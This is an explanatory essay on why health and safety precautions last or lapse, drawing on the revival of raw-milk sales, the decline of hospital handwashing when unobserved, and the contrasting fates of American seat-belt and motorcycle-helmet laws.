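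The fall in milkborne deaths is compatible with the results of Anderson and colleagues, who saw no benefit from cleaner-milk rules. They studied limits on how many bacteria milk could contain, whereas the newer study looks at orders to heat it. A city could set a strict limit and rarely test for it, and contemporaries complained that inspections were costly and infrequent. This difference may help explain why heating beat the clean-milk approach across a whole city. Neither study tested certified milk itself, which may have been very safe for the few households that bought it.

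Economists measured how many lives pasteurization saved only after dairies had been heating most of the nation's milk for generations, so such evidence was not the reason it spread.

### Raw milk returns

National law came late and left a large gap. In 1924 the U.S. Public Health Service wrote a model milk ordinance, and 46 states have since adopted all or much of it. It is voluntary, however, and *Mycobacterium avium ssp. paratuberculosis in the Food Supply* (Kuenstner and Kuenstner, 2021) explains that a state can override its pasteurization clause by statute, regulation or mere policy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not ban interstate sales of packaged raw milk for human consumption until 1987. The ban does not apply to sales within a state or to raw cheese aged for at least 60 days.

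Since then states have steadily loosened their own rules. According to a June 2026 ProPublica investigation, about 27 states allowed raw-milk sales around 2001, and nearly all now do in some form. Other recent counts are lower, apparently because they differ in how they treat arrangements such as herd shares, in which customers own part of a herd and take milk from it. Ungar and Aleccia (2026) reported in *Risk of paralysis, bacteria, even death is no match for Americans’ thirst* that by late April 2026 legislators in 18 states had introduced more than 40 bills that year to make raw milk easier to get. A bill in Congress would stop federal agencies from blocking shipments of raw milk between states where it is legal.

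Few Americans drink raw milk. ProPublica puts the number at more than 10 million, or about 3 percent of the population. Polzin, in *Raw Milk in the U.S. (Cow’s Milk)*, a guide for the dairy industry, puts it below 1 percent in a given year. By either estimate, the legal requirement to pasteurize is eroding much faster than the practice. Large dairies have no commercial reason to stop pasteurizing, and they have a reason to defend it, because a scare over raw milk could make shoppers wary of all milk. Polzin's evidence for such spillovers comes from recalls of ice cream and infant formula, so nobody knows how large the effect would be for milk.

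ProPublica investigated Raw Farm, a California dairy that is the country's largest producer of raw milk. It has about 1,400 cows, takes in around $30 million a year and charges $19 a gallon. Its methods resemble those of certified milk, with modern laboratory testing added. Workers clean and inspect the udders before milking, and technicians test each batch for four kinds of dangerous bacteria.

Regulators have nevertheless linked the farm to 233 illnesses in eight outbreaks since 2006, with at least 40 people hospitalised. Its founder, Mark McAfee, disputes many of these cases. The farm may not show the best a raw dairy can do, since McAfee told ProPublica that it had turned some batches containing harmful bacteria into cheese, though he later said it had stopped. But dairy scientists say some contamination is unavoidable on any farm, because bacteria are in the soil, on the walls and in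 the cows.

The federal government has been unable or unwilling to stop him. In the 2000s he labelled raw milk as pet food and shipped it to other states, while telling customers they could drink it. A judge ordered him in 2010 to stop selling it outside California, and officials later found repeated violations. In 2024 the FDA told the farm to destroy cheese made from contaminated milk, but in January 2026 the government dropped its court action without giving a public reason. By then the health secretary was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had promoted raw milk and drunk it at the White House.

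Two months later, health agencies linked the farm's products to another outbreak of *E. coli*. Nine people fell ill, over half of them children under five, according to CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026). The FDA closed its investigation on 30 April without enforcement action. McAfee said his sales were the highest ever.

The trend in state law counts against the idea that visible harm protects a precaution. Food poisoning from raw milk is quick, and investigators can often trace it to a single farm, yet the outbreaks have not reversed the trend. Whether people recognize the harm evidently depends on whom they trust. Some customers ProPublica met at the farm doubted that the latest outbreak had happened. Unlike water treatment, pasteurization is also easy to avoid, because one family can buy raw milk while its neighbours keep drinking pasteurized milk.

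Some critics of raw milk now think regulation is the best they can get. Mary McGonigle-Martin, whose seven-year-old son nearly died in 2006 after drinking milk from McAfee's farm, wants the FDA to regulate raw milk as strictly as pasteurized milk. McAfee says he agrees. A Missouri bill would let shops sell raw milk from farms that meet the standards of the Raw Milk Institute, which McAfee founded. Coit's commissions also set private standards for raw milk, but unpaid doctors ran them.

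In October 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics renewed its call to end the sale of raw milk and raw dairy products nationwide, as Waldman (2026) reported in *American Academy of Pediatrics Renews Call for Ban on Raw Milk*. Nearly half of the illnesses from raw dairy occur in people under 20, according to the statement's lead author, quoted in DairyReporter's *Renewed call for raw dairy ban amid H5N1 concerns* (2026). The academy also warned of the newer danger of bird flu, which has spread among dairy cattle and can remain detectable in refrigerated raw milk for up to five weeks. It blamed the continuing illness mainly on misinformation about raw milk's benefits and on people underestimating the risk, according to Beach (2026) in *Pediatricians' research shows dangers of raw milk*. The academy had already endorsed a nationwide ban in December 2013, as the Los Angeles Times reported in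 *Pediatricians advise pregnant women, children against drinking raw milk* (2013), but Congress did not pass one.

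## Why does handwashing in hospitals decline when nobody is checking?

Pasteurization moved the work of making milk safe from family kitchens to a few plants, but hospitals have found no equivalent for clean hands. Doctors and nurses have to clean their hands again for every patient, which makes hand hygiene an extreme case of active protection. Good evidence of its value has existed since the 1840s, yet hospital staff often clean their hands less than half the times they should.

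### Semmelweis and the chlorine wash

The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. From about 1840, doctors and medical students worked in the first, and midwives and their pupils in the second. The day of the week determined which clinic a woman was sent to. In 1846, 11.4 percent of the women in the first clinic died, compared with 2.8 percent in the second. Most of the deaths were from childbed fever, an infection that sets in soon after birth. Women in Vienna knew which clinic was worse and tried not to arrive on its days.

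Ignaz Semmelweis was an assistant physician in the first clinic. In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from autopsies to women in labour. The midwives' pupils did not attend autopsies, which explained why their patients did better. In mid-May he made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

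In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) recalculated the first clinic's death rates from the figures Semmelweis published.

| Period | What happened in the first clinic | Deaths per 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | Doctors and students regularly attended autopsies | 11.3 |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | A different assistant was in charge, and he and his students rarely did autopsies | 4.9 |
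| April 1847 | Semmelweis returned and resumed autopsies | 18.3 |
| May 1847 | Chlorine washing began in the middle of the month | 12.2 |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Chlorine washing continued | 2.0 |

Deaths first fell before anyone used chlorine, while the doctors were keeping away from corpses, and rose when Semmelweis, who dissected most mornings, came back. Both changes fit his theory, so the early fall doesn't show that the wash did little. Record-keeping cannot explain the improvement. In bad months before the wash, staff had moved sick women to other wards, so their deaths did not count against the clinic. Stang and colleagues calculate that to produce the low death rate of 1848 this way, staff would have had to move about 360 dying women, eight times the number of deaths recorded that year.

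Compliance with Semmelweis's handwashing rule slipped within months. In September 1847 the death rate rose to 4.6 percent, and he blamed students and junior doctors for washing carelessly. In October infection from a woman with a discharging cancer caused another cluster of deaths, because staff washed when they entered the ward but not between patients. Semmelweis extended the rule to cover each examination and supervised the students more strictly. In 1848 the first clinic's death rate was 1.3 percent, the same as the midwives'.

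Most of Europe's leading obstetricians rejected Semmelweis's theory. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, attribute much of this to bad timing. A friend of Semmelweis announced the results in late 1847, when the death rate with the wash, including the bad autumn, averaged 3.0 percent. A misprint of 912 births for 312 also made the death rate before the wash look like 5.6 percent instead of 7.8. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, attributed the difference to natural variation. A professor in Copenhagen agreed, and doubted that the speck of matter under a doctor's fingernail could kill anyone.

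Semmelweis made things worse for himself by turning down an invitation to present his findings to Vienna's medical society in 1849, publishing no full account until 1861, and insulting his critics in open letters. His theory was also unwelcome because it implied that doctors had been killing their patients, as Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran (2025) note in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*.

Semmelweis left the clinic in March 1849 after Klein refused to extend his appointment. The two brothers who succeeded him, Carl and Gustav Braun, rejected his theory. They kept the chlorine wash in principle, but the clinic practised it half-heartedly, and Semmelweis suspected them of letting students ignore it. By 1854 the first clinic's death rate was back up to 9.1 percent. Lapsed washing probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the death rate in the midwives' clinic was also high that year,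 at 6.2 percent.

Many doctors elsewhere adopted the wash without accepting the theory behind it. About thirty years after Semmelweis introduced it, Louis Pasteur grew streptococcus bacteria from the blood of a woman with childbed fever. Germ theory resolved the objection from Copenhagen, since a speck of living matter can multiply. It gave doctors a much better reason to clean their hands, and they now needed to do so far more often because any patient, not just a corpse, could be a source of danger.

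### A hundred times a shift

The World Health Organization (WHO) asks health workers to clean their hands at five moments: before touching a patient, before a sterile procedure, after contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings. A nurse may face up to 100 such moments in a 12-hour shift, according to an official American estimate quoted in UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. Washing with soap and water as WHO instructs takes 40 to 60 seconds, so 100 washes would take more than an hour.

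Fatigue seems to matter. Hengchen Dai and three colleagues analysed electronic records from more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 hospitals. On average, staff cleaned their hands on 43 percent of the occasions that called for it at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35 percent at the end.

Staff also get no sign that handwashing has worked. Contaminated hands look clean, and a patient who develops an infection days later could have caught it from any of a dozen people. Even a hospital that tracks both compliance and infections may not see the benefit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two month by month at a large hospital in Wuhan in *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* and found only a weak relationship that could have been due to chance.

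When hospital staff skip handwashing, the person harmed is often someone else. *Assessing the COVID-19 legacy on hand hygiene* (De Morais, Saalfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports what trained students saw when they secretly watched staff in three intensive care units of a Brazilian teaching hospital. In the adult unit, staff cleaned their hands on 50 percent of occasions before touching a patient and 81 percent afterwards. Cleaning beforehand protects the patient, while cleaning afterwards also protects the worker. But in the newborn unit, the figures were 82 and 87 percent. Staff can evidently be almost as careful for a patient's sake as for their own, perhaps when the patient is obviously fragile.

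### What the auditors see

Official compliance rates vary widely. Australian hospitals reached 86.8 percent in the latest national figures, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Action saves lives* (2026), although emergency departments have consistently missed the 80 percent benchmark. AIHW's *Hand hygiene* reports that public hospitals were already at 86 percent in early 2023, so the rate has held steady under a national audit programme that dates from 2008. But the commission has loosened the checking a little. It made one of its three yearly audits voluntary in 2023 and stopped publishing that audit's results in 2025.

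The Provincial Health Services Authority (PHSA), which runs British Columbia's specialised health services, reported hand hygiene compliance of 59.4 percent for July to September 2025 in its *Staff Hand Hygiene Audit Results* (2025). Its published rate for April to June 2026 was 32.4 percent. PHSA audits different units each quarter, which may explain some of the fall. Interior Health, another authority in the province, reported about 76 percent in early 2025 in its *Hand Hygiene Compliance* (2025), with nurses at 79 percent and physicians at 64 percent.

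Hospitals usually measure handwashing by sending someone to watch, and staff behave differently when they notice the observer, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Staff at a large Canadian hospital cleaned their hands three times as often when they could see an auditor, according to Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014).

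*Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) measured how long auditors' effect on handwashing lasts. On two transplant wards in Toronto, electronic dispensers counted every use while auditors came and went. In the room nearest an auditor, staff used the dispensers 9.9 times an hour, compared with 4.0 times otherwise. The effect was weaker further from the auditor and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

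The effect of being observed differs a great deal between hospitals. *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, a review of nine studies, found estimates ranging from a 6.9 percent fall in adherence to a 65.3 percent rise. An audited rate therefore partly shows what staff can do when they are paying attention. Automatic sensors, which keep counting when no auditor is there, tend to give lower figures. *Automated hand hygiene monitoring increases the understanding of poor compliance behaviour* (Hansen, Iversen and colleagues, 2019) reports that sensors on two Danish wards recorded an average of 46 percent in 2018. The gap between that figure and Australia's 86.8 percent may be due as much to how compliance was measured as to how often staff cleaned their hands.

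### The pandemic peak

COVID-19 gave health workers an urgent personal reason to clean their hands. At the University of Chicago Medical Center, where sensors track compliance at patients' doors, the rate rose from 54.5 percent in September 2019 to a peak of 75.5 percent early in the pandemic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hand washing temporarily spiked during pandemic, Chicago hospital finds*. Within four months it was back to its old level. CMM's *Hospital Staff Handwashing Efforts Decline Despite the Pandemic* (2021) gives the later rate as 51.5 percent. Vaccines were not yet available, so the danger was still serious when compliance fell.

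At a hospital in Wuhan, handwashing compliance stayed high for longer. Discreet observers recorded 90.3 percent compliance from October 2021 to January 2023, while the hospital was auditing strictly and correcting staff on the spot. China then downgraded its COVID controls, the hospital stopped its extra efforts, and compliance averaged 82.6 percent over the next eighteen months. Fear of the disease and close supervision ended at about the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

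The Brazilian hospital kept a small part of its gain. Compliance was 61 percent in 2017–18 and averaged 66 percent between late 2021 and the end of 2024. But it varied widely in the later period, from 87.8 percent in the spring of 2022 to 53.7 percent two years later.

Waligóra, Tobolewska-Kielar and Kielar (2026), in *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff*, tracked how much alcohol rub a surgical ward in Warsaw ordered. Orders came to 40 millilitres per patient per day in 2019, 320 in 2020 and 40.5 in 2024, so almost none of the increase lasted. The amount of rub is a crude measure of compliance. An earlier audit at the hospital had started from 49 percent compliance, so cleaning their hands on every required occasion would only have about doubled the amount staff used. They may also have used more rub each time, or wasted some.

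The Warsaw hospital had a dispenser at every bed, posters at workstations and a compulsory yearly test, but nobody watched staff or gave them feedback. Waligóra and colleagues think monitoring and feedback were what was missing, and point to a Finnish hospital where hand hygiene improved over six years with regular observation and immediate feedback. Their own data support this only weakly, because use of alcohol rub across the whole Warsaw hospital rose by 36 percent between 2022 and 2024, also without monitoring, and neither trend was statistically significant.

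### Badges that never stop watching

If an auditor's effect fades within an hour, a hospital could try monitoring its staff continuously. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 42 hospitals that did this. More than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units wore radio badges that recorded each time they used a soap or sanitizer dispenser. The study followed some units for up to three and a half years, until August 2013, and captured about 20 million occasions for hand cleaning.

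Dispenser use rose from 28.4 times per bed per day in the 17 days before badge monitoring began to 46 at its launch. Caregivers without badges did not change their behaviour, which suggests that the badges caused the increase. Use kept rising until about the twentieth month, then slowly declined. After three years it had returned to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above the level before the badges. The researchers calculated that at this pace the gain would take ten years to disappear, though that projects the trend far beyond the period they observed.

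Some units stopped tracking individual staff, but their dispensers kept counting uses. Dispenser use in those units fell below its original level, from 35 uses per bed per day before monitoring to 28.4 after it ended, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The starting figure for the whole study is also 28.4, so one of the two may be an error, but the study's abstract confirms that compliance ended up lower than it began.

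This seriously weakens the idea that habit sustains precautions. Staff had cleaned their hands more often for months or years, with the same dispensers in the same places, but the improvement ended when the tracking did. Perhaps hand hygiene has too many different cues to become a single habit. A driver fastens a seat belt once, when getting into the car, while a nurse has to notice each of the five moments while doing other work.

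The researchers suggest that the badges "crowded out" the caregivers' own motivation. On this account, people who used to clean their hands because they cared about patients came to do it because someone was recording them, so they had neither reason once the recording ended. Dai admitted in *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that the team had no data on the underlying psychology.

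Crowding out does explain the most surprising result, that compliance fell below its starting level after the badges were removed. If the badges had merely added pressure, removing them should have returned compliance to that level. But the drop could also have had other causes. Staff may have taken the end of tracking as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand hygiene. Or the units that dropped the badges may have been short of money or losing experienced nurses, either of which could have reduced compliance anyway.

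Another of the study's findings is some evidence against crowding out. Units where staff had cleaned their hands more often before the badges were introduced gained more from them. If tracking displaces inner motivation, one might expect the most conscientious units to gain least. But those units may have had better managers who made good use of the data. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to end monitoring in randomly chosen units and ask staff about their motives before and after. Whatever the cause, a monitoring programme that lasts only a few years could leave patients worse off than before it began.

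### Making it easier

Hospitals can also make hand cleaning less burdensome. Alcohol rub takes 20 to 30 seconds, about half as long as soap and water, and a bedside dispenser saves the walk to a sink. In the best-known trial, Didier Pittet and his colleagues promoted bedside rub throughout Geneva's university hospitals, along with posters and feedback on performance. Compliance rose from 48 percent in 1994 to 66 percent in 1997. Washing with soap and water hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from alcohol rub.

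That is a substantial gain, but staff still didn't clean their hands on a third of the occasions that called for it. The campaign also included feedback, so the rub may not explain the whole improvement. In Brazil, alcohol rub's share of hand cleaning rose from 13 to 39 percent after the pandemic, while compliance rose by only five points, apparently because much of the rub replaced soap instead of adding to it. Lowering the burden helps, as the burden explanation predicts, but a task that takes only a few seconds is still easy to skip when it comes up a hundred times a day.

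### Gloves and the worker's own safety

During the AIDS crisis, hospitals adopted precautions that many staff had more reason to want than handwashing. Health workers could catch HIV or hepatitis B from a patient's blood, and they could not tell by looking who was infected. In 1987 the Centers for Disease Control therefore recommended universal precautions, which meant treating every patient's blood as infectious and wearing gloves to handle it, with gowns, masks and eye protection where blood might splash. Unions representing health workers had already petitioned for a binding rule, and in 1991 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, issued one. The rule, which is still in force, requires employers to supply the equipment free, train staff every year, offer hepatitis B vaccine and ensure that staff use the protection.

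It is not clear that glove use has held up better than handwashing. Pierce and Kelsey (2026) surveyed 432 staff in a nine-hospital system in North Carolina, where audits showed that compliance with both hand hygiene and protective equipment rules had declined since the pandemic. Staff said they followed the hand hygiene rules 96 percent of the time and the equipment rules 94 percent of the time. They estimated that their colleagues followed each set of rules 89 percent of the time. These estimates are generous, and "protective equipment" covers more than gloves, but they provide no evidence that equipment rules in general are easier to sustain.

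Gloves for handling body fluids may be an exception. In Wuhan, compliance with hand cleaning was lowest just after contact with body fluids, when one might expect staff to be most worried about themselves. When the researchers excluded occasions when staff wore gloves, the rate rose to 87.5 percent, in line with the other moments. Staff apparently wore gloves to protect themselves during the dirtiest work, but often didn't clean their hands after taking them off, a step that also protects the next patient.

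Self-protection explains this better than the supply of equipment does. Employers provide hand rub as well as gloves, and the Warsaw ward had rub at every bed when use of the rub fell back to its old level. A precaution can hardly survive without supplies, but providing them is not enough to make people use them.

The effect of the legal duty is harder to judge, because the law mostly requires what is already in the worker's interest. OSHA's rule requires employers to ensure that staff wash their hands after removing gloves, a step that staff in Wuhan, who were under different laws, seem to have skipped. The same rule requires glove use, so comparing how often American staff wear gloves with how often they wash after removing them would help show what the law adds. Because OSHA's job is to protect workers, its rule does not require anyone to clean their hands before touching a patient.

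## Why did seat-belt laws last when motorcycle helmet laws were repealed?

By 1979 more than half the American states had repealed or weakened their motorcycle helmet laws, while every state except New Hampshire now has a seat-belt law for adults. Better evidence for belts can't explain that difference, because belts and helmets are about equally effective. In a crash, a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45 percent, slightly more than a helmet cuts a rider's. The two are alike in most other ways that might affect how long a precaution lasts. Both protect only the wearer, both prevent injuries that happen within seconds, and police can see from the roadside whether someone is wearing one.

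### The car that would not start

Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but few people wore them. NHTSA wanted to solve this with passive protection, mainly airbags. When carmakers resisted, the agency let them fit a reminder instead, starting in January 1972. A light flashed and a buzzer sounded for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers defeated it by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it. Observers found belts in use in 18 percent of cars with the buzzer and 16 percent of similar cars without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

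NHTSA next required ignition interlocks, from August 1973, in all new cars without automatic protection. These cars would start only if the people in front sat down first and then fastened their belts, so leaving a belt permanently buckled no longer worked. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) traces the interlock to the White House, which intervened after Henry Ford met President Nixon in 1971. Albaum had sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which sponsored his history, and he is open about not being neutral on airbags.

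The interlock raised belt use more than any earlier American measure had. In a study of cars at 138 sites in and around six cities, 59 percent of drivers wore belts in 1974 models, which had the interlock, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. In a NHTSA study in 19 cities, the figures were 67 and 28 percent. In rental cars, however, belt use was only slightly higher with the interlock (56 percent) than with the buzzer (about 50 percent), probably because people don't bother to disable equipment in a car they are about to return. A third of the rental drivers said they would disconnect such a system if it were in their own car.

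That rental study was the only test NHTSA is known to have funded before it required the interlock nationwide. According to the Transportation Research Board, the public was largely unprepared for it. The sensors were unreliable, the belts of the time were clumsy, and a driver could not even idle the engine without buckling up. General Motors, Chrysler and two other carmakers had asked NHTSA to drop the requirement because they expected breakdowns. NHTSA replied that these concerns were speculative and that quality control was the carmakers' job.

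By 19 October 1973 the agency had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, over 98 percent of them hostile. Many owners had the device permanently disabled, often with a mechanic's help, and belt use in the new cars began to fall. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw as saying that Congress got more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired.

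In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to ban the interlock requirement, after a debate full of stories about stranded motorists. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the volume and anger of their mail had impressed members. The Senate voted the same way, 64 to 21. The final law, signed in late October, gave the Department of Transportation 120 days to end the requirement and limited buzzers to eight seconds. When NHTSA tested the resulting short reminder on rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with it wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those without.

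The interlock had doubled belt use, but it lasted little more than a year. Drivers were not organised, but there were millions of them, and each had to deal with the interlock on every trip. Most had not worn belts before, so it also forced a new behaviour on them. Forgetting played no part, because Congress acted when the burden was most obvious.

### A bargain with the carmakers

There was already evidence for requiring people to wear belts. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first law to do so in December 1970. Observed use rose to 75 percent in cities and 64 percent in rural areas. In the first nine months, deaths of car occupants fell by 24 percent in metropolitan areas and 13 percent elsewhere, compared with the same period a year before.

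At least twelve American legislatures considered belt bills in 1972, but none passed one. In 1973 Congress offered states up to 25 percent more highway-safety money if they required belts, but it cancelled the offer the next year along with the interlock requirement. The public disliked compulsion. In a 1978 survey, people preferred automatic protection in new cars by two to one over laws or devices that forced them to buckle up.

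Seat-belt laws came out of a long fight over airbags. In 1977 NHTSA ordered carmakers to install automatic protection. The Reagan administration cancelled the order, insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the administration. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection starting with 1987 models. Under the rule, the requirement could lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had adequate belt laws.

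This gave carmakers a strong reason to want belt laws, since their cars already had belts, while airbags were expensive. They set up a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, and sent senior executives to persuade state legislators. New York's law, the first in any state, took effect on 1 December 1984 with a $50 fine. Officials there said 70 percent of people were complying within a year. Elsewhere the campaign met fierce opposition. David Hollister, who introduced a belt bill in Michigan, got hate mail comparing him to Hitler, and at least eight states rejected such bills.

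Many of the new laws set fines too low to qualify for the escape clause or were too hard to enforce, so the clause never applied and carmakers still had to install the automatic protection they had hoped to avoid. But the laws remained after they stopped being useful to the industry, and they covered 93 percent of Americans when Traffic Safety Now closed in 1992.

Enforcement was weak in most states because legislators had compromised. Under a primary law, a police officer can stop a driver for being unbelted. Under a secondary law, the officer has to stop the car for something else first, such as speeding, and can then add a ticket for the belt. In 2002 only 17 states had primary laws. Belt use averaged 80 percent in those states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, compared with 69 percent elsewhere. By May 2025, 35 states had primary laws, and NHTSA found that the gap had shrunk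 to 3.2 percentage points, with belt use at 91.9 percent under primary laws and 88.7 percent elsewhere. These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of primary laws, because states where people already favour belts are probably more willing to pass them.

Seat-belt laws could be repealed too. Massachusetts voters repealed their state's new law in 1986, and the legislature did not pass another until 1994. Police there still cannot stop a driver solely for a belt violation. Belt use in the state reached a record 85.5 percent in 2025, according to The Recorder (2026), but that was well below the national figure of 91.3 percent.

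Britain also passed its seat-belt law only after a long fight, with Weston (2023), in *Paternalism in Historical Context*, counting at least ten attempts between 1973 and 1981. The law took effect in 1983 as a three-year trial, and Parliament made it permanent in 1986. Sunset clauses usually endanger precautions, but this one may have helped by letting doubtful MPs vote for an experiment and giving the public three years to get used to the law.

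American drivers began wearing seat belts gradually. The share wearing them rose from 11 percent in 1980 to 49 percent in 1990, according to federal figures quoted in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. Many believed that belts worked long before they wore them. In a carmakers' study reported in 1985, 86 percent of Americans believed that belts saved lives, but only 41 percent wore them.

### Helmet laws and federal money

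Helmet laws spread much faster than belt laws because states stood to lose money without them. The Highway Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government withhold all highway-safety funds and a tenth of highway-construction funds from states that did not meet federal standards. A 1967 standard called for a helmet law. Only 11 states had one then. By the end of 1969, 40 did, according to *A Case for Helmet Use* by Livingston, a senior NHTSA official who favoured the laws.

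By 1975 only California, Illinois and Utah had not complied with the federal helmet requirement, and the secretary of transportation began proceedings that could have cost them money. Congress stopped him with the Highway Safety Act of 1976. Livingston and others describe this as the end of federal power to require helmet laws, but the wording preserved in the U.S. Code's *Highway safety programs* (1995) only bars the department from requiring helmets for riders aged 18 or over. Under that wording, the department could still ask states to cover younger riders.

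That remaining power was weak. The same amendments ended the threat to withhold construction money, which was the larger sum, and no longer required the department to insist on every standard in every state. Three decades later, Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire still had no helmet law of any kind (Insurance Journal, 2008), so the federal government evidently did not make them require helmets even for children.

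The states acted quickly. By 1979, 27 of them had either repealed their helmet laws or limited them to riders under 18.

Congress tried again in 1991, with a funding condition that required states to have both a belt law for people in front seats and a helmet law for all riders. The penalty was mild. A state without both laws would keep its money, but 1.5 percent of its main highway funds would move from road building to safety programmes in the first year, and 3 percent each year after that.

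In 1995, after lobbying by motorcyclists, Congress removed helmets from the condition but kept seat belts. The belt penalty remains in force, at 2 percent, according to the U.S. Code's *Use of safety belts and motorcycle helmets* (2024). Since 2015, Congress has barred the Department of Transportation from funding any state or local programme to check helmet use, while most states run yearly campaigns, with federal support, to catch unbelted drivers.

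Arkansas and Texas dropped their all-rider helmet laws in 1997, and Kentucky, Louisiana and Florida had done the same by 2000. Pennsylvania ended its 35-year-old law in 2003, and Michigan ended its own in 2012. Most of these states kept a rule for young riders, which does little for safety because about 95 percent of the motorcyclists who die in crashes are 21 or older.

### What happened after repeal

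Congress was worried by the first wave of repeals and ordered a study of their effects in 1978. Observers counted helmets at selected roadsides in several states. In Colorado, 99.7 percent of riders wore helmets before repeal. After repeal, use fell to about 60 percent in Colorado, Kansas and South Dakota. Among riders who crashed, helmet use fell from 94 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

Motorcyclist deaths nationwide rose 46 percent, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979. Similar increases followed the second wave of repeals. Eltorai, Simon and colleagues (2016) collected the following results in *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States*.

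| State | Repeal | Rise in motorcyclist deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 1997 | 21 percent |
| Texas | 1997 | 31 percent |
| Kentucky | 1998 | 50 percent |
| Louisiana | 1999 | 100 percent |
| Florida | 2000 | 25 percent |

Some of these increases are too large for repeal alone to explain. If a helmet cuts the risk of death by 37 to 42 percent, and use among riders who crash falls as it did in the 1970s, deaths should rise by roughly 25 to 38 percent. Even if every rider had worn a helmet before repeal and nobody did afterwards, the rise would be at most about 72 percent, so lower helmet use alone cannot explain why Louisiana's deaths doubled. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a notice about helmet rules, lists growing motorcycle sales and an ageing group of riders among the explanations offered for rising deaths in these years.

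Louisiana restored its law in 2004, but its death rate did not return to the level before repeal, according to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*. This also suggests something else had changed. When California began to require helmets in 1992, deaths fell by 37 percent. Helmets alone could achieve about that much only if no one had worn them before, so the law may not explain the whole drop.

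However, the Arkansas, Texas and Florida figures are close to what one would expect from the drop in helmet use, which is not seriously disputed. The Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Recommendation Regarding Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws* (2014) found strong evidence that all-rider laws reduce deaths and work much better than laws that cover only some riders.

Teoh's *The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States* estimates the total deaths from repeal by a method that avoids some of these problems. Teoh used the numbers of helmeted and unhelmeted riders killed each year to work out how many riders wore helmets in states with and without all-rider laws. He then calculated that 22,058 of the motorcyclists killed from 1976 to 2022, or 11 percent, would have survived if every state had had such a law, as reported in ABC News' *Another study points to correlation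 between helmet use on motorcycles*.

Teoh based his estimate on the shares of killed riders who were and weren't wearing helmets, so growth in riding alone would not show up as an effect of repeal. But he had to assume that riders in the repeal states would have obeyed a helmet law at the same rate as riders elsewhere, and his employer, the insurers' institute, campaigns for such laws. Even so, 11 percent seems plausible and perhaps surprisingly low, since many riders wear helmets without a law and many die in crashes despite wearing one.

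### The argument from liberty

Opponents of helmet laws have usually accepted that helmets work. The American Motorcyclist Association required helmets in its own races while objecting to laws that compelled riders to wear them on the road.

This view rests on John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. According to *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, Mill worried that governments would abuse the power to protect people from themselves and would misjudge what was good for them. Both worries apply to helmet laws. An adult who rides without a helmet endangers almost nobody else, and only the rider knows how much the pleasure is worth.

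The danger of motorcycling itself strengthens the case against helmet laws. Per mile travelled, a motorcyclist is about 30 times as likely to die in a crash as someone in a car. A government that allows motorcycles already accepts that adults may take a very large risk for enjoyment, so it is hard to see why it should forbid the smaller extra risk of riding without a helmet. The British politician Enoch Powell warned that if the state could punish people for risking injury to themselves, no part of life would be exempt. Others in Parliament asked whether mountaineering would be next.

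The usual reply is that other people bear the consequences. Public funds pay for most of American motorcycle crash victims' medical care, according to Eltorai and colleagues, and riders without helmets are more likely to be uninsured. In the British debates, supporters of seat-belt laws cited the strain on the health service, the widows and children, and the ambulance crews who had to clear up after crashes. By 1979–80 they put the cost of not wearing belts at £100 million a year.

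The argument that helmet laws are justified by costs to others is weaker than it looks. *Harm and Helmets*, a work of political theory, argues that such costs do not justify a safety rule unless the rider's own good is also considered. If the problem is the hospital bill, the state could require riders to carry insurance instead of wearing helmets. Michigan's 2012 law partly does this by letting riders aged 21 and over go without a helmet if they have extra medical cover. Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative member of Parliament, called the cost argument "repulsive" because he thought the point of a national health service was to share such bills without asking who was to blame.

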